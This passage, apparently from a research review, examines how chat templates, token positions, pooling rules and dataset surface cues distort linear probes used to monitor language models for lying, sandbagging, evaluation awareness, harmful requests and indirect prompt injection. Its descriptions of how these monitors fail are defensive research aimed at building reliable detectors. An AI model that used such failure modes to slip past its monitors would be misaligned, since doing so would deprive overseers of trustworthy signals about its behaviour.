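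The same ambiguity affects the truth probes to some extent. The truth of a statement about Paris doesn't change with the template, but a question followed by "Answer:" prompts the model to form a judgement that it may not form when only reading the statement. A probe trained after that cue could be reading the model's judgement, while a probe trained on bare text could be reading something else that correlates with truth. The close alignment between the differently worded questions fits this account, as does the fact that the direction hardly moves without the answer cue. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers. A test would take statements that a model judges wrongly and check whether the probe follows the judgement or the truth under each template.

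## Chat tags, the token that is read, and pooling

Much of the rotation that Poulis and colleagues found in their truth probes came from the cue "Answer:", which followed the statement and supplied the token that the probe read. The probe's input also depends on the role tags, which are set by the code that prepares the prompt, and on which tokens are passed to the probe, which is set by the code that runs it. Two research groups can therefore put the same sentence into the same question and still train their probes on very different vectors, sometimes without reporting these settings.

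### How two programs wrap the same sentence

Because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, text added after a sentence does not change the activations on the sentence's tokens, while text added before it can change all of them. Whether a difference in the text that two programs add can affect a probe therefore depends on where that text falls relative to the tokens the probe reads.

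| Difference between two programs | Activations on the sentence's own tokens | Activation at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A user tag before the sentence, or none | Can change | Can change |
| The sentence in the system turn, or in the user turn | Can change | Can change |
| One start-of-text token, or two | Can change | Can change |
| A closing tag after the sentence, or none | Stay the same | Comes from a different token |
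| A marker that opens the assistant's reply, or none | Stay the same | Comes from a different token |

Some of these differences come from default settings. Hugging Face advises developers to leave out the marker that opens the assistant's reply when they prepare chats for fine-tuning, but its text-generation pipeline adds the marker by default. A researcher who trained a probe on activations from chats prepared for fine-tuning and then ran it on live conversations would read a closing tag in training and an opening tag in use. Formatting the chat as text and tokenising it later can also insert the start-of-text token twice. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt the model's performance, and because the extra token comes first, it can affect every activation after it.

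If the last message belongs to the assistant, the program can either treat it as an unfinished reply and let the model continue it, or close it and open a new turn. The words are the same in both cases, but in the second the model processes the rest of the reply after an extra closing tag and opening tag.

Moving a text to another role can change what the model does with it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing only the role tag around an identical text affected whether models explicitly flagged an error.

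The contents of the system turn can matter just as much. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to rank true replies above false ones. They collected true replies from Llama 3.3 70B in its ordinary assistant role and false replies from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther. They put both kinds of reply after the same system prompt, using either one that told the model to be a helpful assistant or one that assigned it the character.

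The average AUROC of ten probes was 0.798 with the assistant prompt and 0.676 with the character prompt, although the replies were the same. One probe, which reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied, fell from 0.991 to 0.328. Another rose from 0.602 to 0.824. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe was the most stable, at 0.978 and 0.976. Its training data include questions where the correct answer disobeys an instruction. Since a character prompt also changes how the model behaves, these differences may reflect a change in the model's state as well as a failure of the probes.

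A change to chat format can also be mistaken for a change in what a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used truth probes to test whether models represented implanted false facts as true. On chat transcripts, the probes gave the false facts moderately high scores, but they also gave high scores to the same facts in the base model, where the facts had not been implanted. The researchers concluded that the probes might generalise less well to chats.

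### Matching the tags across training stages

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues gave an early warning about role tags in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 note of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team. Their classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using activations from the model's middle layer. Some classifiers took the raw activations as input, as an ordinary probe does, and others took dictionary learning features.

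Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions (one million in the larger of the two experiments) and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a mention of dangerous pathogens, so a researcher can look up what a classifier relies on. This is much harder with raw activations.

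This method uses three sets of training text, one each for the language model, the dictionary and the classifier. Bricken and colleagues found that the dictionary and classifier text had to mark turns with the tags "Human" and "Assistant" if the language model's text did, and omit them otherwise. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the feature-based classifiers. Bricken and colleagues report that consistent tags were also important for classifiers on raw activations, but they give no numbers, so the size of that effect is unknown.

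Truth probes trained on bare statements in an instruction-tuned model break this rule. Results from von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the reading position can matter more than the tags. They trained such a probe on the last token of simple statements about cities and Spanish words, then tested it on chat replies from Llama 3.3 70B. When true and false replies followed the same character prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.607. Reading the end-of-turn token instead raised it to 0.898. Wrapping the training statements in a chat as well gave 0.885, so the tags added nothing on this test. The tags did help on another test, where the system prompt describes a character's false belief without telling the model to express it. There, the AUROC was 0.791 with the tags and 0.465 without them.

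Von Klinski and colleagues prefer the end-of-turn token because it has little meaning of its own and is the same in every example. The improvement in transfer did not carry over to the other two models they tested, for which they report only the combined effect of changing the token and adding the tags. With both changes, AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.668 on Gemma 3 27B and from 0.626 to 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B.

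### Last token, average or maximum

Published probes differ widely in which tokens they use. Of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared, one uses the last token of a statement, another uses the final token of the assistant's answer, and two are trained on every token of a statement except the last five. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the set of tokens available to a probe the detection mask.

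For a probe direction w and activations h₁ to hₙ from these tokens, the three common rules for combining them give these scores:

last token: w·hₙ

mean: (1/n)(w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)

maximum: the largest of w·h₁, …, w·hₙ

For a linear probe, averaging the scores across tokens gives the same result as averaging the activations first and then scoring the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe using the average of the scores.

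The order of scoring and pooling does matter for the maximum, and studies use "maximum" for two different operations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* takes the largest token score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, take the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens and score the resulting vector with the probe. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and w is (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the largest score is 3. The coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0. This vector combines values from different tokens and may not resemble any activation the model produced.

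When a probe reads the last token, the template's other tokens affect the score only through their influence on that token's activation. But the probe then depends heavily on how the prompt ends, and the position can determine which property it finds. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the last token of a user's instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it. The first mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse. These properties often occur together, so a probe for harmful requests could score well at either position in ordinary tests. Its results on harmful requests that the model accepts would still depend on the position.

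With mean pooling, every token in the detection mask contributes to the score. If the text has n tokens with an average score of s, and the template has k tokens with an average score of c, the result is

score = (n·s + k·c) / (n + k)

The template thus shrinks the text's contribution to the pooled score and adds a shift, and both effects depend on the text's length. Suppose a template has 20 tokens, all placed before the text, with an average score of 2. A positive text of 180 tokens with an average score of 0.5 then gets a pooled score of 0.65. A negative text of 20 tokens with an average score of −0.5 gets 0.75, which is higher than the positive text's score, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

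Restricting the mask to the inserted text removes the terms k and c from the formula, but template text that comes before the inserted text can still influence its activations. Averaging over the whole response also makes the result depend on the response's format, such as its headings, tags and explanations, even when the probe uses no prompt tokens.

Maximum pooling is less sensitive to dilution, because one strongly positive token is enough to give a text a high score. But that token can come from the template. If a template word always scores 2, every text whose own tokens score below 2 gets a score of 2, and the probe cannot rank these texts. Longer texts also tend to get higher scores by chance. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest of 10 would average about 1.5 and the largest of 100 about 2.5. Real token scores are not independent,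 but a more verbose layout can still raise the maximum without any change in the property of interest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also tests a compromise that averages the scores within a sliding window and takes the largest average, which reduces the influence of a single odd token.

Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. A trained query vector scores the tokens, and the probe classifies the weighted average of their activations. The learned weights may help the probe ignore a template, but training on only one template could also make it rely on a word that other templates lack.

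Neither last-token reading nor pooling is best for every task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling on the grounds that a single activation contains only a compressed version of the earlier text, so information can be lost at any one position. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classifies sentences by whether they concern environmental, social or governance matters. It reports that last-token reading was best for the environmental task and maximum pooling was best for the other two.

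Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic datasets and one that they call "human". Taking the maximum of each feature or activation over the whole prompt worked better than reading the last token on the synthetic datasets, but worse on the human one. A researcher who had only synthetic prompts would therefore have chosen the rule that did worse on the human ones. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why the results differed. One possible reason is that pooling over the prompt gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features, and so many more chances to pick up peculiarities of the synthetic data.

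Bricken and colleagues' most demanding test of surface form used harmful and harmless prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. The feature-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, and the one on raw activations reached 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original versions. They took this as evidence that features may generalise better to unfamiliar formats. However, the test changed the entire text, not just the template around it, and in later comparisons across many datasets, probes on features did worse on average than logistic regression on raw activations.

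### Deception probes and the end of the response

A researcher tested deception probes on small open models and reported in two 2026 blog posts that the effect of a template depended on the pooling rule. The data were honest and deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, released by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. One dataset contains role-played dialogues, another concerns insider trading, and the third contains multiple-choice answers, some of which show sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

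The researcher ran these texts through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and averaged the activations over each response. The researcher trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, then tested it on the other two datasets. On held-out responses from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 transfers to another dataset, it was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play reversed the ranking on sandbagging in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. A developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to flip the sign of the scores.

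These transfers change the kind of deception, the subject and the format all at once. The role-played responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses follow a fixed structure with tags. In a follow-up, the researcher rewrote each sandbagging response as "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the answer the model had chosen, and compared probes that average the whole response with probes that average only its last four tokens. The researcher trained both probes on role-play, each with its own pooling rule. The researcher chose four tokens using exploratory data from Llama-3.1-8B and fixed the design before running the main test on 912 responses with Llama-3.2-3B.

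| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original responses | AUROC on fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The interval treats the trained probes as fixed, so it excludes variation from retraining them. Even on the original responses, the ranking is either strongly reversed or slightly better than chance, depending on which tokens are used. The reversal in the first post therefore comes partly from averaging over the whole response. Neither rule produced a useful detector, and with the fixed template both ranked honest responses above deceptive ones more often than not.

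The researcher later found that the program had started a new assistant turn in some training examples where it should have continued an existing reply. Correcting this shifted each of the four AUROCs by less than 0.01, and the difference between the two changes became 0.395. The mistake made little difference here, but it affected only some of the training responses and none of the test responses.

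The experiment does not show that format caused the original reversal. It uses only one template, which also removes the reasoning that helped get a response labeled as sandbagging. The probe then has to recover the label from a short sentence that may not express any deception. The template also puts the answer near the end, so if the answer is a single letter, the last four tokens are mostly fixed words. Removing only the tags from the responses did not noticeably improve transfer in the exploratory tests. The main test covers one model, from the Llama family, and the template hardly changed the whole-response score in exploratory tests on Gemma-2-9B. The researcher also found that a question's source alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, and could not rule out that the probes used this clue.

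### Reading the example instead of the end of the prompt

If the end of the prompt is so sensitive to the template, reading the example's own tokens might be safer. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurements in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They gave Llama, OLMo and Qwen models five tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a scenario is plausible. Each prompt had an instruction before the example, an instruction after it, or four solved examples instead of an instruction. They trained some linear probes to predict the correct answer from the average activation over the example's tokens, and others to predict it from the model's output tokens.

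Across the three kinds of prompt, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction on the example's tokens and by 2.2 points on the output tokens. An unrelated instruction to count occurrences of the letter "a" lowered accuracy by 2 points on the example and 10 points on the output.

Waldis and colleagues also intervened in the model directly. A model moves information between tokens through attention, so they blocked attention from the instruction to the example while the output could still use both. Probe accuracy on the example's tokens fell by only 0.8 points, and the accuracy of the model's answers fell by 4 points. When they blocked attention from the instruction to everything after it, the answers became 58 points less accurate, while the probes lost 0.8 points on the example and 3 points on the output. (Some of the 58 points may come from the model no longer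 knowing that it should answer yes or no.)

These results show that the instruction has little effect on how well a linear probe recovers the label from the example's tokens. They do not show that the activations stay the same, or that a probe trained with one instruction would work with another. Each probe was tested under the same condition it was trained in, so the figures are the diagonal entries of a train-test grid. In the earlier worked example, a rotation ruined the original probe, but the retrained probe still scored 0.998. Waldis and colleagues also found that probes under different prompts agreed more often about individual examples when they read the example's tokens, but two probes can agree on most examples and still use different directions.

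It is plausible that probes on example tokens transfer better between templates, but this is an inference. Words after the example certainly cannot affect the activations on it. For words before the example, the best direct evidence comes from Poulis and colleagues, who found that putting a question before a statement, with nothing after the statement, barely changed the probe direction. The results of von Klinski and colleagues on Llama suggest the opposite, since reading the last token of the statement transferred much worse to chat replies than reading the end-of-turn token. However, that test also moved from isolated facts to replies in character, so it changed more than the template. A direct test would run the same template grid twice, once with the probe on the example's tokens and once on the last token of the prompt.

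Even if example tokens are more stable, they are unsuitable for some labels. When the instruction comes after the example, the example's activations contain no information about the instruction, so a probe on them cannot predict whether the model will follow it. Waldis and colleagues found that probe accuracy on output tokens correlated strongly with the accuracy of the model's answers (a rank correlation of 0.62), while probe accuracy on example tokens did not (−0.15). A monitor that predicts the model's behavior may need to read the later tokens, where the template has more influence.

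## When the format itself predicts the label

In a template grid, every template contains both positive and negative examples, so the template doesn't predict the label. Many probe datasets lack this safeguard. Researchers often take positive examples from one source and negative examples from another, and the sources differ in layout, length and wording as well as in the property of interest. Any such difference is a surface cue, a feature that predicts the label without being the property itself. A probe can score perfectly using only the cue, and a test set from the same two sources will not reveal this.

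### The two missing combinations

Suppose that all the positive examples are in format A and all the negative ones in format B. In the earlier model of activations, with the same label vector a in both formats, positive examples average m_A + a and negative ones average m_B − a. The difference between the class means is

(m_A + a) − (m_B − a) = d + 2a, where d = m_A − m_B

Here d is the difference due to the format and 2a is the difference due to the property. The best linear probe points along d + 2a, so the longer d is relative to 2a, the more the probe's output depends on the format.

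As before, let a have length 2 and the noise a standard deviation of 1. Let d have length 6 and be perpendicular to a, and put the threshold halfway between the class means. The probe then flags these shares of examples as positive:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 99.98% | 8% |
| Lacks the property | 92% | 0.02% |

*Values calculated from the model. The training data contain only the top-left and bottom-right cells.*

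A test set with the same pairing also contains only those two cells, and the AUROC on it is almost 1. On the other two cells the AUROC is 0.025, because the probe ranks nearly all the negative examples in format A above the positive ones in format B. In this model, the ranking reverses whenever d is longer than 2a.

Even so, the probe has learned something about the property. Within format A alone, it would rank positive examples above negative ones with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.998 for a probe trained on both classes in that format. A probe can therefore flag almost all harmless text in the wrong format and still detect the property to some extent. A developer with this data can't make the usual comparison with a retrained probe, because each format contains only one class.

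Statistical correction can't show whether a probe detects the label or the format when each class has its own format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues took deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems from three benchmarks, one for each type, with 250 problems from each. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels coincide. They then removed from the activations everything that the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict linearly. Accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. But removing the source removes the average difference between the classes, whatever its cause, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even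 if the probe had detected the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may discard genuine signal. Separating the two explanations would take new data, with several types of reasoning in one format.

The pairing of cue and label doesn't have to be perfect to cause problems, and a test set with all four combinations of cue and label doesn't always reveal them. Klein (2026) proves the second point in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, let N be 1 or 0 depending on the cue, and let a probe's score be T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative one at most α, so the AUROC is 1. Yet changing the cue alone changes the score by α.

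To measure this, Klein trained many linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, using data in which a cue agreed with the label 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Klein then edited test texts to flip only the cue, and divided the average change in score by the gap between the two classes. In one task, probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the cue. At 90% agreement, dozens of probes had nearly the same AUROC, about 0.998, but switching the subject's gender moved their scores by between 9% and 42% of the class gap.

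Klein's results also show that a probe can rely on a cue with no natural connection to the property. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive product reviews (66% and 68%). When Klein selected training reviews so that this wording agreed with the label 90% of the time, probes for negative sentiment relied on it at least as much as on words like "not", which are naturally associated with negative reviews. At 50% agreement, most of the systematic reliance disappeared. These cues concern wording and content rather than layout, but the same should apply to layout.

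### Evaluation awareness and the look of a benchmark

Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and users' requests rarely do. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, often train on this very contrast. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset with all four combinations:

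| | Benchmark layout | Free-form layout |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening turns from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogues |
| Ordinary use | ShareGPT requests rewritten in benchmark layout | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the requests by the benchmark they would suit, then rewrote only those that fit one. Its instructions were to preserve the task and add no mention of an evaluation.

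Devbunova controlled for two other cues. The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the user messages, so Devbunova selected user messages to match the benchmark's length distribution, which left 1,076 examples of each. The rewriting had also sometimes filled in an answer. A probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as "evaluation" with these leaked answers in place, and 94% to 95% after their removal. The leaks had reduced the measured effect of the layout, presumably because a question with its answer filled in looks less like a benchmark item.

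The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. The paired probe trained on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, they labelled these shares of each group "evaluation":

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue turns | User messages | Rewritten requests |
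|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions follow the layout in every column, and the figures hardly changed between layers 8 and 31. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in a formal, academic style but kept the free-form layout, the standard probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so tone does not explain the result.

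This is convincing evidence that the standard training data teach a probe to detect benchmark layout, at least in this one model, but much weaker evidence about what the model itself represents. The labels record where each text came from, which the text itself may not reveal. A user's request in the form of a four-option question looks like a test question to any reader, so the model might well represent it as one. An opening line of dialogue, without the question that follows it in the benchmark, may contain no sign of a test.

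The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on a random fifth of the same four groups it had trained on, so it could have learned to recognise each group. The dialogue turns would be easy to recognise because they are shorter than the other texts and Devbunova did not match their length. The paired probe also failed on new evaluation sources. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench "evaluation". Devbunova takes this to mean that such probes are not general safety monitors, but it could also mean that the paired probe had only learned to recognise its training groups. A better test would hold out one source from each group.

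Another way to control for layout is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in the property being probed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The prompts in each pair share a task, style and length, but the wording of one suggests a real user and the wording of the other suggests a test. The probe direction is the average difference between the paired prompts' last-token activations. Because no pair contrasts a benchmark with a chat, the probe cannot have learned that contrast from the training data.

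Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on real user prompts and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. The direction therefore transferred from 16 short pairs to unfamiliar text, and they report that random directions did not explain this. However, reporting the best layer makes the transfer look stronger, and at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5. Heidari and colleagues also note that the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length. A direction can overlap with those differences by accident even if its training data contained none of them. Matched test data is therefore still needed when the training pairs are matched, and Devbunova's rewritten requests would be a natural starting point.

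### Harmful requests and the datasets they come from

Safety probes often have the same weakness, because their harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes of this kind on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe was a support vector machine on the last token's activation in the final layer. Accuracy was above 98% when training and test examples came from the same pair of datasets.

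They then took harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, combined them with harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on three new datasets. Dolly contains harmless instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which for a dataset with only one class is simply the share that the probe flags or doesn't flag. Putting everything in terms of flagged prompts makes the results easier to compare:

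| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
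| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

On all seven models, every probe caught fewer than half of the harmful requests in a new dataset, and some flagged harmless instructions more often than harmful requests. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the scores had only shifted or the probes had lost the ability to rank the requests. Small shifts matter less, though, when a probe flags 0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 10% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, because it does worse than guessing at that threshold.

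To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. These mostly scored above 95% on the original pairs of datasets, so the test hardly required a language model. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the requests' sentence patterns, the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%.

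Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional patterns, meaning the typical phrasing of harmful requests in these datasets. They also found that the probes depend on trigger words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the safe half of XSTest, which contains innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already scored 94% to 98% on the original datasets, which supports their account.

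However, the rephrasing test used only harmless requests, so the probes might have scored anything in GPT-4o's phrasing as harmless. If so, they would still depend on wording, but perhaps in a different way from the one Wang and colleagues describe. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would have shown how many the probes still caught.

Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and each answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The information was therefore probably available in the models, though the question itself may have prompted them to work it out. Probes trained on more varied data can also do better. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 safety datasets and tested each probe on a dataset absent from its training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench requests against a fixed pool of harmless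 prompts was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when the probe read the end of an added instruction to classify the input. An instruction to choose between unexplained labels A and B worked about as well on average as one that named malicious and benign inputs.

These scores are far better than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, although they measure ranking rather than accuracy at a fixed threshold. But the harmful and harmless prompts still come from different datasets, so surface cues may contribute to the scores, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

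### Matched negatives for planted instructions

The clearest evidence that better negative examples can repair a probe comes from work on agents, which use tools to read emails, files and web pages for a user. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, a technique called indirect prompt injection. An injection also makes the text longer and changes its layout, so surface cues are hard to avoid.

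*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* demonstrates this with malicious banners on screenshots of web pages. A probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. It separated pages from clean ones equally well when the banner contained gibberish in the same font, colour and position. The same probe's AUROC for ranking malicious banners above gibberish ones was 0.489. Its AUROC for ranking malicious banners above harmless instructions was higher (0.718), so it may have detected some of the banners' meaning. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 test cases of each kind.

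Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended such tests to text and then changed the training data to address the problem. They ran six open models as agents in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office workspace, Slack and travel booking applications. The attacks used six templates. The probe reads the last token before the agent acts and should flag it if the agent has just read an injection.

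In the standard data, the negatives are other moments in the attacked conversations. These differ from the positives in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers that describe only these features:

- the step number
- the number of messages so far
- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message is a tool output
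- the length of the prompt
- the length of the latest tool output
- the total length of all tool outputs

This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model or the words. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the standard test provides little evidence that they detect anything more than this classifier does.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore constructed matched negatives, examples that share a positive's format and context and lack only the property of interest. Each attack has two. The clean twin is the same moment of the same task in a run without an injection. The look-alike has the same formatted block, but with a harmless notice in place of the attacker's request. They also made a plain version of each attack, which keeps the request but removes the block. A good probe should flag the plain attack but neither of the matched negatives.

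They compared a standard probe with a new one that was also trained on clean runs, look-alikes and plain attacks. The new probe also fitted its linear classifier differently, so they trained a third probe with the new fitting method on the standard data. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at the default threshold of 0.5. "Seen" applications also appeared in training, though mostly with different tasks, while "new" applications did not.

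| Probe | Clean twins, seen | Look-alikes, seen | Plain attacks, seen | Clean twins, new | Look-alikes, new | Plain attacks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 98% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| New fitting, standard data | 59% | 95% | 97% | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New fitting, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 96% | 6% | 10% | 58% |

In seen applications, the matched negatives removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss in detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed over 40% of the plain attacks. Many of these misses seem to come from a general drop in scores. The AUROC for plain attacks against clean twins rose from 0.78 with the standard probe to 0.85, so the ranking improved even though detection at the fixed threshold got worse.

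Which probe works better in a new application depends on how the developer sets the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath measured how many successful attacks, meaning those the agent obeyed, each probe caught. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the new probe caught a median of 82% and the standard probe 80%. When it was set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the new application, the standard probe caught 87% and the new probe 74%. A threshold this strict is higher than most clean twins' scores, so it hides much of the standard probe's weakness.

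Each kind of matched negative mainly reduces false alarms on examples of its own kind. In seen applications, adding only clean twins to the standard data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Matching the position also mattered. When Kale and Vishwanath added the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation, the probe still flagged 45% of twins.

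Kale and Vishwanath also varied the number of templates among the positives. The new probe flagged 30% to 55% of plain attacks in new applications, depending on the model, when trained with one attack template, and 51% to 81% when trained with all six. The share rose in every model, so variety in the positives seems to help a probe recognise an attack that appears without a template. But the probes trained on six templates also had more positive examples, and they flagged more clean twins and look-alikes in every model. Some of the gain may come from higher scores on all inputs. Their AUROC for formatted attacks against clean twins was no higher than with one template, and in three models it was lower. Kale and Vishwanath don't give the corresponding AUROC for plain attacks, which would show how much of the gain came from better ranking.

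### Checks for surface cues

The easiest check is a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that uses the text but not the activations. It usually counts words, giving more weight to rare ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the strict rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common label.

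In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier was nearly as accurate as the probes at detecting flattering or overly agreeable responses. Its AUROC was within 0.01 to 0.03 of theirs for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. The test therefore contains enough verbal cues to produce nearly the same score without the model, so the score is weak evidence of what the probes detect. The small gap doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words.

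Comparing a probe with text-only classifiers is more informative on examples with misleading cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict three features of the capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all three right 94% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for the text-only classifiers. On requests with deceptive wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the text-only classifiers' to between 36% and 39%, so the probe evidently captured something they missed.

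A probe can beat a word-based classifier without detecting the right property, because word counts leave out many surface cues. They ignore the order of the text and usually its line breaks, and a classifier given only the latest message can't use the length of the conversation. A baseline should therefore include the length, layout and position of the text as well as its words. The seven conversation statistics cover some of these.

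The next check is to fill in the missing cells by swapping formats, as Devbunova did, and to report the results for each cell separately. The standard probe's accuracy averaged over all four cells would be about 50%, which doesn't show that its errors follow the layout. The rewritten examples also need checking, because a language model may leak answers, change the meaning or leave traces of its own style. Rewriting the examples in every cell with the same model would keep that style from becoming a new cue. Klein used two language models as judges to reject faulty edits, and in one dataset they accepted only 41% of the edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score changes when neither the property nor the cue does.

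The swapped examples can also guide the choice of probe, as long as the final test uses different ones. On the biographies, Klein chose the Qwen probe that did best on examples that reversed the usual pairing of gender and profession, instead of the one with the highest overall AUROC. This reduced the effect of gender edits from 22% to 13% of the class gap, and overall AUROC fell by only 0.001. Those examples can't be the only criterion, though, because a probe that used only gender, with the usual pairing reversed, would score perfectly on them.

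Matched negatives test a probe more directly and don't require retraining it. To make them, an experimenter removes the property from each positive example and leaves everything else in place. The AUROC of the originals against their matched versions then measures how well the probe ranks examples with the property above those without it, and the share of matched versions that score above the threshold is the false-alarm rate.

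The matched negatives should cover every format that the positives use. Kale and Vishwanath trained on harmless look-alikes in only one of their six attack templates. When they put harmless notices into two of the others, the new probe flagged a median of 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 11% in the template that had look-alikes in training. Those two templates had appeared only in attacks during training, so their format still predicted the label.

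## Prompt templates as stand-ins for real users

Matched negatives and swapped formats remove surface cues from a test, but the test still contains only the templates its designer thought of. Users word the same request in many ways, so researchers often test a classifier on several templates and treat the results as an estimate of how well it will work for users. This estimate is sound only if the templates resemble a random sample of what users write.

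### The average user and the worst case

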